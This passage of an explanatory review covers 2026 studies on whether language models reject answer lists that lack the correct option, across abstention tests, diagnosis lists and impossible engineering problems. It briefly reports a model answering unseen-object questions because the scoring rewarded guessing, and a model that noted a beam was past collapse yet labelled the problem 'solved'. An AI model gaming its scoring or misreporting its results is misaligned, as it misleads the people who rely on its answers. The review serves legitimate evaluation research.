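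These figures are probably worse than the same models could achieve, because Eltahir and colleagues switched extended reasoning off or set it to the minimum. The models had to answer almost at once, without working through the passage. The comparison between models still suggests that accuracy on questions that have an answer is a poor guide to how a model will behave when no listed answer is correct. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both scored about 75% on the pooled questions that had an answer, but Gemini 3.6 Flash gave false answers to 27.8% of the questions that had none, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so on 69.8%.

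Models are also worse at rejecting wrong options that resemble the right one. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, gave pictures of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and food to models that can read images. When the right description was missing and the others described similar things, the models correctly chose "None of the above" only 3% to 33.5% of the time. When the wrong options came from an unrelated subject, the models rejected nearly all of them. Image classifiers have the same weakness. This is a problem for medical diagnosis, because the wrong diagnoses on a doctor's list usually resemble the right one.

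### The same question with and without its answer

A model may abstain often because it is cautious. To separate caution from noticing that the right answer is missing, researchers can ask the same question twice, once with the right answer on the list and once without it. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* with 194 questions drawn from research papers about the Arctic. Each version had four answers and the option "I abstain from answering". In the second version, another wrong answer replaced the right one. They gave each version to each of eight models three times, with reasoning effort set to high.

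The table shows five of the models. The first column follows approximately from the accuracy figures that Wilcox and colleagues report.

| Model | Right answers when listed | Abstained, answer listed | Abstained, answer missing | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 63.0% | 74.1% | +11.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 36.1% | 46.9% | +10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 48.5% | 51.0% | +2.5 |
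| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55% | 6.4% | 10.3% | +3.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 52% | 0.0% | 1.5% | +1.5 |

When the correct answer was listed, the eight models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Removing that answer raised abstention by an average of only 5.05 percentage points. After correction for running eight tests, the change was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1.

Astra abstained on 74% of questions with no right answer listed, but also on 63% of those with one, so the third column alone overstates how well it spots a faulty list. Its caution was partly well placed, since it was right about nine times in ten when the right answer was listed and it chose an answer. That amounts to roughly 34 right answers and 3 wrong ones per 100 questions. When the right answer was removed, it gave 26 wrong ones. If it abstained on the same questions both times, then about 11 of the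 34 right answers became abstentions and the other 23 became wrong answers, which means Astra usually picked a substitute even on questions it could answer.

Lack of knowledge can't fully explain why Terra so rarely abstained when the correct answer was missing. When the answer was listed, Terra never abstained and got 52% right. If it guessed at random among the four choices whenever it couldn't work out the answer, that score means it could answer about 36% of the questions without guessing. It could therefore have detected a missing answer in up to about 36% of cases, but it abstained in 1.5%. This estimate is rough because models can also raise their scores by eliminating implausible options.

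Two features of the test may have made the change look smaller than it was. "I abstain from answering" covers both "undecided" and "none of these", so a model that is torn between two options will choose it in both versions, and removing the right answer can't change its reply. Language models also wrote the questions, and other models checked them, but no Arctic scientist did. If some of the supposedly wrong options are right, a model that chooses one has not made a mistake.

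### Telling a model how sure it should be

A model given the chance to abstain won't necessarily do so at the right times. Adam Kalai and colleagues have proposed stating a confidence threshold in the prompt, such as 75%, and scoring answers so that a model does best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the idea on 12 versions of small open models. The questions were short, factual and answerable, and had no list of options, so abstaining meant "undecided".

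Mentioning abstention in the prompt affected how often the models abstained much more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average, and adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. Moon also increased the threshold from 50% to 90%, which should have made the models more cautious, but abstention fell by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

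This made them much too cautious at the lower threshold of 50%, where models with the extra line answered only 7% of questions and got 82% of those right. Moon compared this with a program that prompts each model to judge whether its answer is correct, adjusts the resulting estimate using questions with known answers, and applies the threshold itself. The program answered 46% of the same questions and got 71% of those right, so the models had declined many questions they should have answered under the rule. But when Moon adjusted the estimates with one set of questions and applied the 75% threshold to a harder set, the program did worse than abstaining on every question would have.

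Larger models may follow such rules better. Moon notes that four leading models in Kalai's study abstained more as the threshold rose, although at 75% and 90% they would still have scored higher by never answering.

Models sometimes guess because the scoring rewards it. In *Seeking in Space* (2026), models explored a scene and then answered questions about the objects in it. In 37.4% of its attempts, Claude Opus noted that it had never seen an object and answered the question anyway. Declining an answerable question earned nothing, so guessing was a rational strategy. Claude Opus rejected none of the unanswerable questions, while GPT-6.1 Terra rejected 84.1% of them, yet Claude Opus still got the best score of any model that had to find its own way around. This situation differs from a list on which every answer is wrong, because these models had too little evidence and looking around the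 room further would have helped.

### Rejecting every explanation of the evidence

A doctor has to decide whether a patient's symptoms fit any diagnosis on a list. The closest test of this so far comes from rheumatology, which treats joint and autoimmune diseases. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, used 70 written cases, each with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses that AI systems had suggested earlier. In 18 cases, none of the suggestions was right. The researchers didn't have to delete the correct answer to create these cases, so the lists were wrong in the way that real lists are.

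Madrid-García and colleagues then added "None of the above" to every list. GPT-6 Luna, which they used in a mode that returns probabilities instead of text, chose that option in 4 of the 18 cases where it was correct and in none of the 52 where it was wrong. If the four choices had fallen at random among the 70 cases, all four would have been correct only about once in 300 tries, so a "none" from this model is worth taking seriously.

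When GPT-6 Luna picks a listed diagnosis, its answer is much weaker evidence about whether the list is complete than an answer of "none". Before the model answers, the chance that a list lacks the right diagnosis is 18 in 70, or 26%. After it picks a listed diagnosis, the chance is 14 in 66, or 21%, so a doctor who relied on it to catch incomplete lists would be only slightly safer. Because only 18 lists were incomplete, the true rate at which the model catches them is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 45%.

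Other tests with evidence don't include the verdict that no listed explanation fits. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) lets models abstain from a psychiatric diagnosis if the information is insufficient, ambiguous or consistent with several diagnoses. These are all reasons to leave the diagnosis undecided, and the instruction doesn't mention evidence that fits no diagnosis. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) asks models for the probability that a single biological hypothesis is true, and supplies the evidence bit by bit. A model could reject a whole list by judging each hypothesis this way, but it would need reliable probabilities to decide when to reject each one. The models' stated probabilities did not match how often the hypotheses were true.

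*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) gave models evidence about a cyberattack in four to six instalments and asked after each one who was responsible. The models rarely changed their first answer.

A model may recognise that a problem is impossible and still answer it. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems, some of which described impossible situations, such as a steel beam carrying more than its collapse load. The models had to return several figures and label each problem "solved" or "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams, although it could calculate the collapse load almost perfectly when asked only for that. In one reply, it stated that the load was beyond the point of collapse, then supplied the figures and wrote "solved".

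Yang and Wang next tested Opus 5 on new designs, asking only whether each load or speed was possible. It rejected every impossible design, including those it accepted when asked for a full solution, and did not reject any possible ones. This supports asking whether anything on a list is right before asking which item is best. But the impossible designs involve a false presupposition rather than an incomplete list, so the method is worth testing on diagnoses too.

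The most recent models in this test did not need the trick. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each rejected all 70 impossible problems, even when the load or speed was only 0.01% over the limit, and rejected none of the 70 valid ones. The failures in the older tests are not necessarily permanent, particularly since Kim and Jung mostly tested small models and models that newer versions have replaced.

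Noticing that a list is wrong is useful only if the model acts on it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a game to study this in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*. The player sees positions from 1 to 16, each labelled 0 or 1, and starts with a family of rules in which every position from some point upwards is labelled 1. If a few labels break the rule, they may be random errors or one-off exceptions, or the true rule may belong to a different family, in which the labels return to 0 higher up. The player can pay to add that family to the list of possible rules.

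Even when a list is probably wrong, paying to extend it may not be worthwhile yet. In one example, the wider family had a probability of 0.71, but the best move could still be to wait or to record an exception, depending on the price, the number of rounds left and which position came next.

As the failures mounted, language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) shifted their predictions of the next label towards the new kind of rule, but did not change their decision about whether to pay for it. When Li, Chen and colleagues told the models how much they would gain and let them reason at length, three models weighed the gain against the price correctly. Their main difficulty was working out from the evidence how much a longer list would be worth.

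### Missing from the list, or known to nobody

GPT-5-mini looked for 1.581 among the options and did not find it. The sum was 1.58198, so the right answer to "Which of these is the sum?" was "none of them". "It is unknown" would have been false, because the model had already worked out the sum. The ideal reply would have given the sum and said that it was not listed, but a test that accepts only a letter or "ABSTAIN" can't record such a reply.

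In almost all of these experiments, somebody knows the missing answer, which is in the answer key, an Arctic research paper or a published case report. A model can therefore pass by solving the problem and checking whether its solution is on the list. This method works well for sums, and it would work for a doctor who recognises a disease that a colleague forgot to list. It wouldn't work for a disease that nobody has described yet. The doctor would have no better diagnosis to offer, and would have to reject each listed one because it predicts symptoms that the patient doesn't have or fails to explain symptoms that the patient does have.

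Before 1915, astronomers had no correct explanation for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Deleting the right answer from an exam question can't show whether a model would cope with that situation, because the model may work out the answer and notice that it isn't listed. A model could be excellent at this and poor at judging how well each listed answer fits the evidence on its own, or the reverse. GPT-6 Luna may have rejected four lists because nothing on them fitted the symptoms, or because it recognised the missing disease, and we can't tell which from its probabilities.

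A single "abstain" option also hides whether a model is undecided, has rejected every option or simply doesn't know something that other people do.

To test whether a language model can recognise that no listed explanation fits the evidence, researchers could invent a process that produces the evidence, so that the model could not have seen that process in training. They would then give the model a list of explanations that sometimes includes the true one, with separate labels for "undecided" and "none of these".

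| What the evidence shows | Right verdict | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| One explanation fits well and the others don't. | That explanation | Declining to choose |
| Two explanations fit equally well. | Undecided | Picking one, or rejecting both |
| All of them fit badly, but one is less bad. | None of these | Picking the least bad one, or answering "undecided" |
| There are too few observations to tell. | Undecided | Rejecting the whole list too early |

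The third row matters most. A model that only compares explanations with one another will pick the least bad one, as the food inspector did, and it can't correct the mistake by recalling the true explanation. The game built by Li, Chen and colleagues comes close to this case, but it offers the player a better family of rules to buy, whereas a scientist whose listed explanations have all failed has to think of one.

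Even this test would use a puzzle whose inventor knows the solution. When nobody knows the answer to a question, researchers can't mark a model's reply straight away. They could record which explanations the model rejects and on what evidence, then wait to see whether the explanation people eventually accept was on the list.
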